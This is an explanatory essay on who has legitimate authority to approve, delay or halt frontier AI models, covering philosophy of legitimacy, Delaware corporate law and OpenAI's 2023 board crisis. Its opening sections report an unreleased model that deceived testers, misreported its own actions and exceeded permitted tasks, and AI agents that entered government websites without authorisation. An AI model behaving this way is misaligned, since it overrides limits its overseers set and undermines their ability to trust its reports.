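# Who may approve or halt a frontier AI system: the legitimacy and revocability of delegated authority

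## Who decides whether a frontier model is released

The leading American AI developers decide internally whether to release a powerful new model to the public. Company staff test the model first, and the results often leave room for disagreement, with some testers worried while others think the safeguards are good enough. The people who make the final decision get their authority from others, usually shareholders, founders or a trust, and a legislature may have set limits on it.

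In September 2026, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reported that in internal tests the model behaved deceptively more often than its predecessor, sometimes failed to disclose accurately what it had done, and tended to go beyond the tasks it had permission to perform. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". According to Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, the company's own researchers had raised the concerns. Neither report names the person or committee within OpenAI that made the decision.

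A frontier model is one at the leading edge of what AI can do, which changes over time. *AI Governance at the Frontier* (Narayanan, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses the term for systems with capabilities "comparable to or slightly beyond the current cutting-edge". *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) uses it for highly capable models that could plausibly pose severe risks to public safety. Lawmakers need something easier to measure. SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, set its threshold at a certain amount of computing power. Countries and American states still disagree on definitions and scope, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, and such details have held up legislation before.

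### The separate decisions

Release is only one of the decisions a developer makes about a model. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, November 2026) cited more than two dozen sources who saw a widening gap between the power of AI and human control over it. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only and whether to continue training new ones. Some thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. The sources show the range of opinion, but two dozen people at companies with thousands of employees give little indication of how common each view is.

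Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, made three of these decisions separately and announced them together on 30 November 2026. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reported that the company had moved the start of its next model's pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a very large body of data, from November to January. Anthropic also postponed the general release of some frontier models until it could better detect and prevent misuse, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*. Finally, it adopted a 14-day wait before using a newly trained model for research on future models. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* connected this step to the worry that AI systems might come to build their successors without human involvement. The wait divides internal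 use by purpose, since safety and security work is exempt and can begin once the company approves the model for internal use.

The table sets out the main decisions and how far a developer can go back on each.

| Decision | Example | Can the developer undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Start or continue training | Begin pre-training in January | Yes: it can stop and later resume, though it loses time |
| Use the model inside the company | Let researchers use it to design the next model | In part: it can cut off access, but the work already done remains |
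| Release the model as a hosted service | Customers send requests to the developer's servers | Yes, at a cost that rises as customers come to depend on the model |
| Publish the weights | Anyone may download the model and run it | No |
| Restrict the model | Ban certain users, cap requests per hour, switch off web browsing | Yes |
| Patch the model | Retrain it to refuse certain requests | Yes |
| Withdraw the model | Take it off the market or power it off | Yes, unless the developer destroys the model |

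Keeping a model inside the company is also a deployment decision, and it can cause harm outside the company. An Anthropic spokesperson told the news site Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. OpenAI disclosed that AI agents (programs that act on their own) had gone beyond their instructions and accessed government websites without authorisation. It then paused training of its most advanced models, in the week before it held back GPT-6.1 Astra.

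The restrictions, patches and withdrawals in the table come largely from O'Brien and colleagues, who catalogued what a developer can do when a model turns out to be dangerous after release. Short of withdrawing the model, a developer can limit access to a list of approved customers, or let only external auditors retrain it. Patches deserve some caution because training a model on human feedback, a common remedy, steers it away from dangerous answers without directly removing the underlying ability.

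A developer can withdraw a model only while it controls the model's weights, the numbers that a model acquires in training and that determine how it operates. With a hosted service, the weights stay on machines the developer controls, so withdrawal is possible. Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta pulled Galactica, a model for scientific text, after three days. O'Brien and colleagues doubt that later withdrawals will be as easy, because other businesses had little time to build on either product. Suddenly shutting down a widely used model could break its customers' applications and, in some industries, cause deaths.

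Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can recall the copies other people hold. O'Brien and colleagues leave such models out of their framework for this reason, calling the restrictions "largely unenforceable". One of their hypothetical scenarios shows how the damage can spread to a company that has not published its weights. The weights of Company B's best model leak, and users of the leaked model develop attacks that defeat the filters on Company C's more capable hosted model. Company C's model then gives out dangerous information, including a process for making airborne rabies. Company C withdraws its own model but can do nothing about the leaked one.

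A company can later reverse a decision to withhold a model, but not a decision to publish its weights. If it holds the model back in October, it can still release it in December, though it loses revenue and ground to competitors in the meantime. Amodei described six weeks as a substantial delay in an industry where a few months often separate the leading American companies.

### One decision, from test to approval

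Procedures differ between companies and often change, but a simplified path from evaluation to approval is as follows. Authority passes from one party to another at nearly every step.

1. Shareholders elect a board of directors and give it authority over the company as a whole. In some companies, founders or a trust choose some of the directors.
2. The board appoints a chief executive and leaves most decisions about products to that person.
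3. Management adopts a safety framework, a published policy that ties dangerous capabilities to safeguards, and assigns a team of evaluators to test models against it.
4. The evaluators test the model during training and again before release. They choose many of the tests, and may hand part of the work to outside specialists.
5. A safety committee or a senior safety official reads the results and recommends release, release with restrictions, or delay. The recommendation is usually advice, which management has asked for and may decline to follow.
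6. An executive with authority from the chief executive, or the chief executive in person, approves or refuses. The board may hear of the decision beforehand, afterwards or only if something goes wrong.
7. Once the model is in use, management relies on a monitoring team to watch for misuse and to restrict the model in an emergency.

The fourth step carries more authority than it seems to, because the executive who approves a release relies on the evaluators' findings, and evaluators who do not test a model thoroughly may miss what it can do. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, compared twelve companies' safety frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Only seven state an intention to draw out a model's full capabilities during testing.

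The frameworks also differ in which decisions they cover. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve and conditions for halting development in eight. Only six had both. The count dates from December 2025, before Anthropic rewrote its policy.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest a security operations centre for the period after release, like the teams that many large companies already keep on duty around the clock against hackers. In one of their scenarios, journalists discover that a political opposition group has used AI agents built on Company A's model to destabilise a small country. The centre's manager alerts the company's chief information security officer, and after an emergency meeting the centre caps the number of requests per hour for everyone except approved customers such as emergency services. These scenarios are recommendations in story form and do not document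 what any company does. O'Brien and colleagues would also let some restrictions take effect automatically. This is a further kind of handover, because the person who chose the threshold at which software cuts off a user made that decision weeks or months earlier.

### Agents, trustees and taking authority back

Each of these handovers is a delegation, in which one party (the principal) gives another (the delegate) the power to decide in its place. The principal may expect different things in return from a delegate who is an agent than from one who is a trustee.

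An agent must follow the principal's wishes. A homeowner who hires an estate agent lets the agent show the house and bargain with buyers, but the owner sets the lowest acceptable price and can replace the agent. A trustee must serve a stated purpose or another person's interests, even against the wishes of the person who gave them authority. If a grandmother puts money in trust for a child's education and later asks to spend it on a car, the trustee must refuse.

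Many people involved in a release decision are part agent and part trustee. A chief executive is close to being the board's agent. Directors are closer to trustees, since under American company law shareholders can vote them out but normally cannot order them to hold back a particular product. Evaluators are in the most awkward position. They are agents because the company employs them and can dismiss them, but their work is of little use unless they report results their employer would rather not hear.

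A principal who regrets a delegation can take the authority back in four ways. Suppose the flat owners in a building have elected a committee to manage it.

- Removal replaces the people: the owners vote out the treasurer and elect another.
- Override reverses one decision: the committee has agreed to have the hallway painted orange, and a meeting of the owners cancels the order.
- Amendment changes the mandate: from now on the committee needs the owners' consent for any expense above £5,000.
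- Termination ends the body: the owners abolish the committee and take every decision themselves.

A delegation can end quietly. In 2023 OpenAI published a plan assigning its Superalignment team to make very capable AI systems follow human intentions. The team had disbanded by the time Narayanan and colleagues reviewed the plan in 2025.

A board that objects to a hosted model can have it withdrawn. If management has published the weights, the board can still dismiss the chief executive, rewrite the safety framework and dissolve the committee that recommended release, but the model will remain in circulation. When a decision can't be reversed, a principal needs control in advance, such as a rule that nobody may publish weights without the board's vote.

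### Authority, power and legitimacy

Legal authority is the right to decide under a law, a company charter or a contract. Practical power is the ability to make the decision happen or to stop it. Different people often hold the two. A thief who copies the weights has the power to release a model but no authority to do so. Researchers at OpenAI did not need a formal vote on GPT-6.1 Astra for their concerns to count. A body can also have a mandate but lack the means to carry it out. Narayanan and colleagues examined five proposals for governing AI, from industry, academia, civil society and two levels of government. All five delegate tasks to particular actors. Four depend on auditors with the capacity and access to inspect AI systems, and four depend on a government with enough technical talent. If those conditions fail, the auditor or agency has formal authority but little ability to use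 it.

Anthropic's postponed training run shows how far one company can control both the evidence for a delay and the decision to end it. *Same Song, New Ticker*, from the newsletter Tech Trenches, objected that nobody outside had seen the original November date and that Anthropic alone would decide when its safety work was good enough to end the delay. The objection about evidence is a little too strong, since *Same Song, New Ticker* concedes that the company had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its stock-market prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, also says that independent evaluators with employee-like access have begun work at the company. The objection about control is harder to answer, because such access may let evaluators see a schedule but gives them no power to change it.

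Legitimacy is the right to decide for other people. A valid charter doesn't establish that right, and neither does control of the servers or wide acceptance, since people may put up with a decision-maker who lacks it. OpenAI's customers agree to its terms of service, but the operators of the government websites that its AI agents entered had not agreed to anything. Amodei writes that safety depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back. If a developer is required to, the decision rests on someone else's authority instead of its own. Amodei wants regulators to have the power to block training and internal use as well as release. Whether a regulator would have a better claim than a company depends on what makes authority legitimate. The main candidates are consent, majority rule, expertise and accountability.

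Arrangements for deciding on a release vary a great deal, and four questions make it possible to compare them.

1. Who made the grant? Nobody can hand over more than they have. Shareholders can give a board authority over their company, but it is less obvious that they can give it authority over risks to strangers.
2. What does the grant cover? A committee that can stop a release may have no say over training or internal use.
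3. Who can revoke it, and by what vote? One person may be able to do it overnight, or it may take a supermajority, a required share of votes above one half, such as 75% or 85%.
4. To whom does the holder answer? Answering to a body means owing it information and reasons, where that body can impose consequences if the reasons are poor.

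## What could make that authority legitimate

Most political philosophy about legitimacy concerns states, which tax and punish people who mostly never chose to live under them. An AI developer does neither, but its decision to release a model can endanger people who had no part in it, so many of the same arguments apply.

In a hypothetical case, the board of an AI developer has given a five-person committee the final word on releases. The next model would speed up drug research worldwide, but the committee estimates a one-in-a-thousand chance that it will help someone start a deadly epidemic. The committee's members are careful and well informed, and they all work for the company.

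Good decisions would not by themselves give the committee a right to decide. Simmons (1999), in *Justification and Legitimacy*, distinguishes a justified state, which is morally acceptable and better than having no state, from a legitimate one, which has a right to rule particular people. That right depends on the state's actual dealings with those people, so a state may have it over some residents and not others. A government imposed on a country by an army would lack the right to rule even if it governed excellently. Simmons also rejects the view, common among social scientists since Max Weber, that a government is legitimate if its subjects believe it is. On that view, a state could make itself more legitimate by indoctrinating its subjects, and an AI developer could do so through effective advertising.

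Simmons has in mind a right to impose and enforce duties. A regulator needs such a right to order a developer to halt a model. A developer that releases a model imposes a risk on strangers but no duty, so its position is closer to a surgeon's. It needs permission to do something that might otherwise wrong those strangers.

### Consent

The classic account of authority by consent is the English philosopher John Locke's *Second Treatise* (1689). Locke argued that people are naturally free and set up a legislature to protect their lives, liberty and property. The legislature is the highest power in the state, but it is a trustee, with "only a Fiduciary Power to act for certain ends". If it plainly neglects or opposes those ends, its power returns to the people, who may place it elsewhere. For Locke, then, authority is legitimate only if people agreed to it and it keeps to the purpose they agreed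 to.

The purpose for which a power is granted limits it, even when the power is very strong. Locke gave the example of a sergeant who can order a soldier to march up to the mouth of a cannon but can't order him to hand over a penny, because winning the battle may require the march but doesn't require the soldier's money. By the same reasoning, a member of the release committee who delays a model to help her own investment in a competitor exceeds her authority, even if the company's rules call the committee's decisions final.

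Critics worried that Locke's doctrine would lead to constant rebellion. He replied that people are slow to abandon institutions they know, and that they put up with serious mistakes until a long series of abuses shows them where their rulers are heading. That patience is risky when one decision can do permanent damage, a problem Locke recognised. He argued that a traveller may kill a highwayman who draws a sword and demands his purse, even if it holds less than a shilling. But the traveller may not hurt a man who agrees to hold £100 while he gets off his horse and then refuses to give it back, because a court can order repayment but can't restore a life. By the same reasoning, a right to sue the developer afterwards may be enough protection against a model that gives bad tax advice, but not against one that could help start an epidemic. Locke added that people have a right to prevent tyranny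 as well as to escape from it, since a remedy can arrive too late to help.

Locke also argued that a legislature may not pass its power on, because the people gave it authority to make laws and not to make other lawmakers. If a statute required AI developers to obey their own safety frameworks, each developer would write the rule that binds it and could rewrite it, which is close to what Locke forbade. It is easier to defend a statute that sets a limit on risk and leaves an agency to judge whether a model exceeds it. Taken strictly, though, Locke's rule would prohibit much of modern government, because agencies write many detailed rules that no legislator has voted on.

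Hobbes, in *Leviathan* (1651), argued for a grant of power that nobody can revoke. He wrote in the wake of the English Civil War and thought the worst inconveniences of government trivial compared with civil war. In the chapter *Of the Rights of Sovereigns by Institution*, he argues that people promise one another to accept whichever ruler the majority chooses. The ruler promises them nothing, so he can't break his word to them. If he had made a contract with his subjects, some of them might accuse him of breaking it while others disagreed, and with no judge above them to decide, they would go back to fighting. Anyone who voted against the ruler must accept him too, or remain in a state of war with everyone else. But subjects owe obedience only as long as the ruler can protect them, because nobody can sign away the right to self-defence.

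Part of Hobbes's case for irrevocable authority applies to AI companies. A committee that can stop a release is of little use if the chief executive can abolish it as soon as it does, and making its authority hard to revoke would protect it. But Hobbes wanted the grant to be irrevocable because he saw no judge above the parties, whereas an AI company operates in a country with courts that can decide whether a committee has broken its mandate. His argument is stronger for rival states, which may have no common court to rule on who broke an agreement to halt training.

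Both philosophers' accounts still require people to have consented. Simmons (1979), in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations*, observed that most people have never been in a situation where express consent to their government was appropriate. If legitimacy requires everyone's consent, a single refusal destroys it. Majority consent doesn't solve the problem, because it binds the people who refused. Hobbes, Locke and Rousseau argued instead that people consent silently by living in a country. Simmons replied that people also live under tyrannies, so this argument would make every government legitimate.

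Silence can sometimes amount to consent. Simmons describes a company chairman who announces that next week's board meeting will move to Tuesday at eight and asks whether anyone objects. Nobody speaks, and the members have agreed to the change. Simmons sets five conditions for reading silence this way:

1. People know that their consent is at issue.
2. They have a reasonable period in which to object, and they know how to do it.
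3. They know when that period ends.
4. Objecting is reasonably easy.
5. Objecting does not cost them dearly.

If a board member can object only by resigning and giving up company benefits, silence is not consent.

The fifth condition matters for people who work at AI companies. In *Principles for the AGI Race* (2024), Saunders, who worked on OpenAI's Alignment and Superalignment teams for three years, described the agreements the company gave departing employees. The agreements threatened employees with losing shares they had already earned, worth millions of dollars, if they said anything negative about OpenAI. OpenAI took steps to undo the arrangement after it became public. While the threat stood, nobody could take a former employee's silence about a risky release as approval.

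Employees consent to some things, customers accept the terms of service, and investors choose to put their money at risk, but none of them can consent on behalf of a farmer in Peru who might catch the disease. For Simmons, consent gives someone else the right to act where normally only the person consenting is free to act. A patient can let a surgeon operate on her, but not on her neighbour. Locke likewise held that nobody can transfer more power than they have. Customers, employees and investors also stand to gain from the release, which makes them poor representatives of people who bear the risk without much of the reward.

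The developer could reply that the farmer will gain too, since the model may produce medicines he needs. Some philosophers hold that taking part in a shared activity can bind people as though they had consented. In Simmons's example, someone who joins a baseball game may have to accept the umpire's decisions without having agreed to them. But the farmer hasn't taken part in any such activity, and he may never have heard of the developer.

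### Majority rule

A government could perhaps consent on the farmer's behalf. Locke accepted the consent of the majority, given directly or through representatives, as sufficient for taxation. Thomas Christiano, in *The Constitution of Equality* (2008), defends majority rule without relying on consent. People who live together need common rules but disagree about what those rules should be. Everyone makes mistakes, and people's judgement tends to favour their own interests, often without their noticing. If one group decides for everyone, the others therefore have good reason to expect its decisions to favour that group, even if it means well. An equal vote treats people as equals in a way that all of them can see, and someone who ignores the result puts their own judgement above everyone else's. On this view, a decision is legitimate if the people who must live with it had an equal say in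 it, or in choosing those who made it.

The release committee fails this test because only its five members have a say. Going back to the shareholders doesn't help, because in most companies they vote by the share, so an investor with a million ordinary shares has a million times the say of an investor with one. The committee could still be useful to an elected legislature. In an earlier book, *The Rule of the Many* (1996), Christiano proposes that citizens choose a society's aims while officials and experts work out the means. A legislature could decide how much risk of an epidemic to accept for the sake of faster drug research, and the committee would then estimate whether a particular model exceeds that limit.

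That arrangement gives a say to American voters but not to the farmer in Peru. People can't easily settle who should vote by holding a vote, because somebody must first decide who may take part.

Robert Goodin, in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007), examined the principle that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say. In its simplest form the principle is circular, because nobody can list the voters until they know the result of the vote. If the committee offered the model as a hosted service to a few American hospitals, the decision would mainly affect Americans, but if it published the weights, the decision would affect people everywhere. Goodin proposes including everyone whom any possible outcome might affect, which would give practically everybody in the world a vote on practically everything. Since no such electorate is likely to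 be created, he also considers limiting what a group may do to outsiders, or making it compensate them. Compensation is little use against an epidemic because, as Locke argued about the highwayman, nothing can make up for a lost life.

Being affected may also be the wrong test. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick describes a woman who receives marriage proposals from four men. Her answer will affect all four deeply, but none of them should have a vote on it. Some critics would therefore give a vote only to people bound by a decision. This works for laws but badly for AI releases, which bind nobody, so the farmer would again have no say. Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey, in *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010), propose giving people power in proportion to what they have at stake. Someone who might lose their life would then have much more power than a competitor who might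 lose sales. Somebody would still have to measure the stakes, and experts disagree about how dangerous these models are. The voters would also need a rule for counting votes, and the choice between a bare majority and a supermajority can decide the outcome.

### Expertise

Members of the committee might argue that they should decide because they know far more about the model than any electorate does. The best-known philosophical version of this argument is Joseph Raz's normal justification thesis, from *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). Raz argues that someone has authority over a person if she would better follow the reasons that already apply to her by treating his instructions as binding than by deciding for herself. A diabetic, for example, already has reason to control her blood sugar. If she does this better by taking the dose her doctor prescribes than by guessing, the doctor has authority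 over her on this subject. The prescription replaces her own calculation and isn't just another opinion for her to weigh. Such authority varies from person to person. Raz notes that an expert pharmacologist may not be subject to the government's authority on the safety of drugs, even though most other people are.

A regulator's order to halt a model fits the thesis fairly well. The developer already has reason not to endanger strangers. Its staff know the model better than the regulator does, but waiting costs them money and they may fear that a competitor will overtake them. A regulator without those pressures could judge the risk better. Unlike one company's committee, the regulator can also address every developer at once. Several companies might each be willing to wait only if the others did, and an order to all of them would let each do what it already had reason to do.

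Raz's thesis applies poorly to the release of an AI system. Raz was writing about instructions, and the committee gives the farmer in Peru none. It exposes him to a risk that he can't reduce by deferring to the committee.

Experts on AI risk also disagree with one another, as the staff of Anthropic and OpenAI did about their unreleased models. A comment on Saunders's *Principles for the AGI Race* points out that people who work on making AI systems safe have reached no consensus on how to handle very capable ones. Doubt can persist even where the science is much better understood. Some scientists on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Calculations suggested that it would not. Saunders says these settled the matter beyond reasonable doubt, but a correction to his essay disputes this, because Enrico Fermi and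 others kept checking them up to the day of the test. Saunders doubts that anyone can calculate the risks of AI as precisely as those of a nuclear test.

Even when experts disagree, some opinions are better than others. A trained virologist can judge better than a passer-by whether a model's instructions for growing a virus would work. But a degree in virology doesn't give anyone special standing to say whether new medicines justify a one-in-a-thousand chance of an epidemic.

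David Estlund argues in *Democratic Authority* (2008) that being right about everything would not by itself entitle the committee to be in charge. He calls the step from knowing better to having a right to rule the "expert/boss fallacy". He thinks authority needs a justification acceptable to every reasonable point of view. Reasonable people can dispute who the experts are, and can suspect that the experts share a bias that their qualifications don't reveal. The farmer may accept that the five members know more than he does and still object that all of them work for the company. Good judgement still matters to Estlund, who requires democratic procedures to be fair and to do better than a coin toss at reaching the right decision.

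Estlund's objection counts for more against a committee that approves a release than against one that stops it. Someone who takes a drunk driver's keys doesn't need to be his boss, because she is preventing him from endangering other people. But halting a model can also do harm. If it delays a new medicine from 2028 to 2030, some patients may die waiting. The committee has to answer to those patients as well, although it can lift a temporary halt if it changes its mind.

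### The power to contest a decision

Philip Pettit, in *Republicanism* (1997), describes a slave whose kind master lets him do much as he likes. The slave still isn't free, because the master could interfere at any time and nobody would stop him. Pettit calls this domination. Someone with power over people does not dominate them if they can effectively contest how that power is used, even if they never consented to it. To contest it, they need reasons from the decision-makers that they can examine, a way to raise an objection, and an impartial body that will hear the objection and can change the result.

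In Pettit's terms, the release committee resembles the kind master. Its members are careful, but everyone else depends on their staying careful. That would remain true even if five better people replaced them, unless outsiders had a right to challenge the committee's decisions. A public health agency, for example, might be able to demand the committee's reasons and appeal to an independent panel with the power to delay the release. If the developer plans to publish the weights, the panel must hear the case before publication. A waiting period such as Anthropic's 14 days before research use could leave time for a hearing, but only if somebody outside the company had the right to request one.

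A competitor might use a challenge to hold up a rival's product, and the committee can't publish everything it knows about a dangerous model without helping the people it is worried about. A panel could dismiss weak cases quickly and hear sensitive evidence in private. Pettit does not ask for every objector to have a veto. In *On the People's Terms* (2012), he says that people who lose should be able to see the result as bad luck rather than as a sign that someone's hostile will controls them. The right to contest overlaps with what the political scientist Mark Bovens calls accountability, since both oblige decision-makers to give reasons.

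### Institutions without an electorate

International bodies have faced a similar problem for decades. The World Trade Organization, for example, makes decisions that affect people who never voted for its officials. *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) sets out a standard for judging such bodies. The standard does not require world democracy, which Buchanan and Keohane considered infeasible for now, or perfect justice, because the world needs working institutions in the meantime. It treats the consent of states as insufficient because many governments do not represent their own people. The table applies the paper's conditions to the release committee.

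| Condition | What it requires | How the release committee does |
|---|---|---|
| Consent of democratic states | Democratic governments continue to agree to the institution | Poorly: its own government may tolerate it, but other governments have agreed to nothing |
| Minimal moral acceptability | The institution does not persist in violating basic human rights | Probably well, unless it repeatedly takes serious risks with other people's lives |
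| Comparative benefit | No feasible alternative would do substantially more good at an acceptable cost of changing over | Uncertain: a public regulator might do better |
| Institutional integrity | Its conduct broadly matches its own procedures and stated goals | Well, as long as it doesn't waive the safety framework under commercial pressure |
| Reliable information | Outsiders can learn enough to check the other conditions and to challenge the institution's goals | Poorly, unless it publishes test results and its reasons |

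For Buchanan and Keohane, an institution's claim to legitimacy is stronger the more fully it meets the criteria of moral acceptability, comparative benefit and integrity, which they don't treat as a strict checklist. Reliable information is especially important because outsiders need it to judge the rest. A company might say that its committee always follows the safety framework, but a reader who sees neither the test results nor the committee's reasons can't check this.

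The comparison with the World Trade Organization is limited because governments created that organisation by treaty, whereas the release committee was created by a private company that profits when the committee approves a release. The consent of democratic states is therefore the hardest requirement for the committee to meet, and better test results can't supply it. A law that gave the committee a defined role would help, but only with respect to the country that passed it.

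### Wider authority or better information

A developer that must decide next month doesn't have time to set up a world electorate. In that situation, Saunders proposes seeking authority that is as broad and legitimate as the circumstances allow. His main example is the Manhattan Project, which the American government kept largely secret from Congress. He thinks keeping a legislature uninformed needs an extremely strong justification. When a risk extends to the whole world, decision-makers should ideally involve people in other countries and find out what the public thinks.

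Saunders accepts that consultation has limits, because it takes time and may reveal secrets to an enemy. But he wants any appeal to secrecy to rest on a specific threat based on current intelligence. Decision-makers can also ask about hypothetical cases in advance. For example, the release committee could ask governments and the public this year what risk of an epidemic they would accept, before it has a model that poses one. At the very least, Saunders wants people without a conflict of interest to take part. He would rule out a group made up only of people with a great deal of money or power at stake. He also has doubts about the engineers, because someone who has spent years making a system safe may find it hard to think clearly about how it could still go wrong.

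Saunders developed these views while OpenAI was drafting its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. The first draft did not rule out releasing a model in the highest risk category, "Critical". When staff discussed the draft, a senior executive asked, in effect, whether they might sometimes want to release such a model anyway. Saunders and several colleagues argued for a commitment not to release one, and OpenAI adopted it. He remained uneasy because the chief executive still had the main say over whether a model was safe enough, and because the framework did not make clear whether anyone outside the company would be involved.

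Saunders also criticised Anthropic over SB 1047, the vetoed California bill. Anthropic had successfully pressed to remove a proposed state office, the Frontier Model Division, arguing that its mandate was too vague and that it might harm smaller developers and innovation. Saunders saw the office as a chance to bring public representatives into high-risk decisions. He conceded that it might have worked badly, but noted that it would only have advised the state's attorney general and could not have imposed fines. He thought Anthropic should have tried to improve the office or replace it with something better.

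Readers on the online forum LessWrong challenged the principle in comments on *Principles for the AGI Race*. One would have emphasised informing people more than widening authority. This commenter argued that there are natural mechanisms for avoiding huge problems if the public knows what a model can do, how the company decides whether it is safe and what that process found. Another worried that a very broad audience pulls decisions towards the lowest common denominator, and quoted an essay by Oliver Habryka, who helps run LessWrong. The essay recommends answering to a small group of trusted people who examine the decisions closely, where a wider audience can see. The person replying, apparently Saunders, admitted that the principle was under-defined and perhaps too idealistic, but still asked whether developers were trying to widen authority at all.

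Another comment described a middle course. The commenter would be fairly comfortable going ahead if the developer published its safety case (its argument that the model will not behave dangerously) and researchers around the world broadly agreed that the remaining risk was small under certain precautions. The commenter would have serious misgivings if only company employees and about ten advisers with security clearances had studied the case. The difference lies in how many independent people have examined the evidence and how far they agree, and none of them needs a vote on the decision.

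The history of the atomic bomb supports both sides of the dispute. In 1945 the physicist Leo Szilárd organised a petition asking President Truman to offer Japan terms of surrender before using the weapon. According to Saunders, the petition went to James Byrnes to pass on, but Truman never saw it. Saunders treats the episode as a warning against giving power to people nobody can hold to account. It was also a failure of information, but the scientists who signed the petition knew about the bomb and still had no power to delay its use.

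Information is most useful when someone who receives it can still act on it. If the committee releases a hosted model and publishes its reasons the same day, outsiders can object and the developer can withdraw the model. If the committee releases the weights instead, publishing its reasons that day is too late to affect the decision, because the weights cannot be recalled.

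## Giving the authority to a company board: OpenAI

A company's board of directors usually has the clearest legal power to stop a release, because it can dismiss a chief executive who refuses to do so. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Although the company's rules allowed this, he was back within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him lost their seats.

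### What Delaware law allows a company to hand over

OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in California but are incorporated in Delaware, so Delaware's company law governs their boards. Under section 141(a) of the state's General Corporation Law, the board manages the company or directs the people who do, unless the statute or the company's certificate of incorporation (the founding document it files with the state) provides otherwise. In most companies, shareholders with a majority of the votes can remove a director at any time without giving a reason. If only some of the seats come up for election each year, shareholders normally need cause, such as serious misconduct.

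The board can pass much of its power to a committee of one or more directors. The committee can't change the bylaws (the company's internal rules) or approve a merger that needs a shareholder vote. The full board can normally dissolve the committee or replace its members by an ordinary vote, even the day after the committee stops a profitable release.

A contract is harder to undo, and a long lawsuit tested how far a contract may bind a board. In 2014, just before listing on the stock market, the investment bank Moelis & Company signed an agreement with its founder, Ken Moelis. The agreement gave him sweeping approval rights over most company decisions, according to Mondaq's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Controversial Moelis Decision*. Nearly nine years later a shareholder, the West Palm Beach Firefighters' Pension Fund, sued, arguing that these rights interfered with the board's management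 of the company, according to DLA Piper's *Delaware Supreme Court reverses Moelis decisions* (2026). In February 2024 the Court of Chancery, which hears Delaware's company cases, agreed and held that a company could limit its board's authority in this way only through its certificate. Shareholders can read the certificate and normally vote on changes to it, but a board can sign a contract without asking them.

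Other companies had similar contracts, and the legislature acted within months. Its 2024 amendment, section 122(18), allows a company to promise a current or future shareholder that it will not take certain actions, or will take them only with someone's approval. On 20 January 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court reversed the Chancery decision (Hoggatt, Hoschander and Goudiss, *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Invalidation Of Stockholder Agreement*, 2026). It held that the founder's rights were at most voidable, meaning they stood unless someone challenged them in time, and that the pension fund had waited too long. The court did not decide whether the agreement had taken too much power from the board. Cooley expects the ruling to make such challenges harder in practice (*Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Moelis*, 2026).

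An AI developer could use section 122(18) to give a charity that owns some of its shares a veto over releases, which a later board could not cancel by an ordinary vote. The developer could also use the section to promise a large investor that it will not delay a release for more than a month without the investor's approval. Both contracts would protect a decision-maker from the board, and the statute applies the same rules whether that decision-maker is a charity concerned with safety or an investor who wants a faster release.

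### What the directors of a public benefit corporation owe

Since October 2025, OpenAI's business has been a public benefit corporation, the form Anthropic also uses. Its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and a public benefit named in the certificate. The board decides how to weigh these three, as a scholar of nonprofit accountability points out in The Conversation's *OpenAI has deleted the word 'safely' from its mission*.

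Suppose that delaying a model's release by two months would cost $2 billion and slightly reduce the chance of a serious cyberattack. A board could defend either delaying or releasing the model as a balance between cost and risk. Section 365 of the statute rules out very few decisions, because directors meet their duty if they are informed, have no conflicting interest, and reach a decision that some person of ordinary, sound judgement could approve.

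Under Section 367, only shareholders can sue to enforce the duty to balance, and they must own at least 2% of the company's shares, individually or together. For a company listed on a stock exchange, shares worth $2 million are enough if that is less than 2%. OpenAI was worth about $500 billion at its restructuring, so a 2% stake would have been worth about $10 billion. People injured by a model can sue the company for the injury, as several families have sued OpenAI over ChatGPT, but they can't sue its directors for striking the wrong balance.

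### The removal of Sam Altman

OpenAI's founders set it up as a nonprofit in 2015. The certificate in its filing with California's charity regulator describes a non-stock corporation, which has no shareholders (OpenAI, 2017). In 2019 the nonprofit created a for-profit subsidiary to raise money, and the nonprofit's board still controlled the subsidiary in 2023. Microsoft invested billions of dollars in the subsidiary without getting a seat on that board.

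The directors also chose one another. Bylaws from January 2016 let a majority of the board add or remove members, according to The Economist's *OpenAI's weird governance structure meant investors had no say*. The earliest tax filings list three directors, Altman, Elon Musk and an employee named Chris Clark, and The Economist found it unclear how they were chosen. The board's authority therefore came from a few founders, and no outside electorate ever renewed it.

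By November 2023 the board had six members, after Reid Hoffman, Shivon Zilis and Will Hurd left earlier that year. Three worked for OpenAI: Altman; Greg Brockman, the company's president and the board's chair; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The three outside directors were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora, the entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Helen Toner of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group. Sutskever and the outside directors made a majority. The bylaws let them remove any director, including the chair, without notice or cause, as AIPressRoom's *How OpenAI's Bizarre Structure Gave 4 People the Power* explains.

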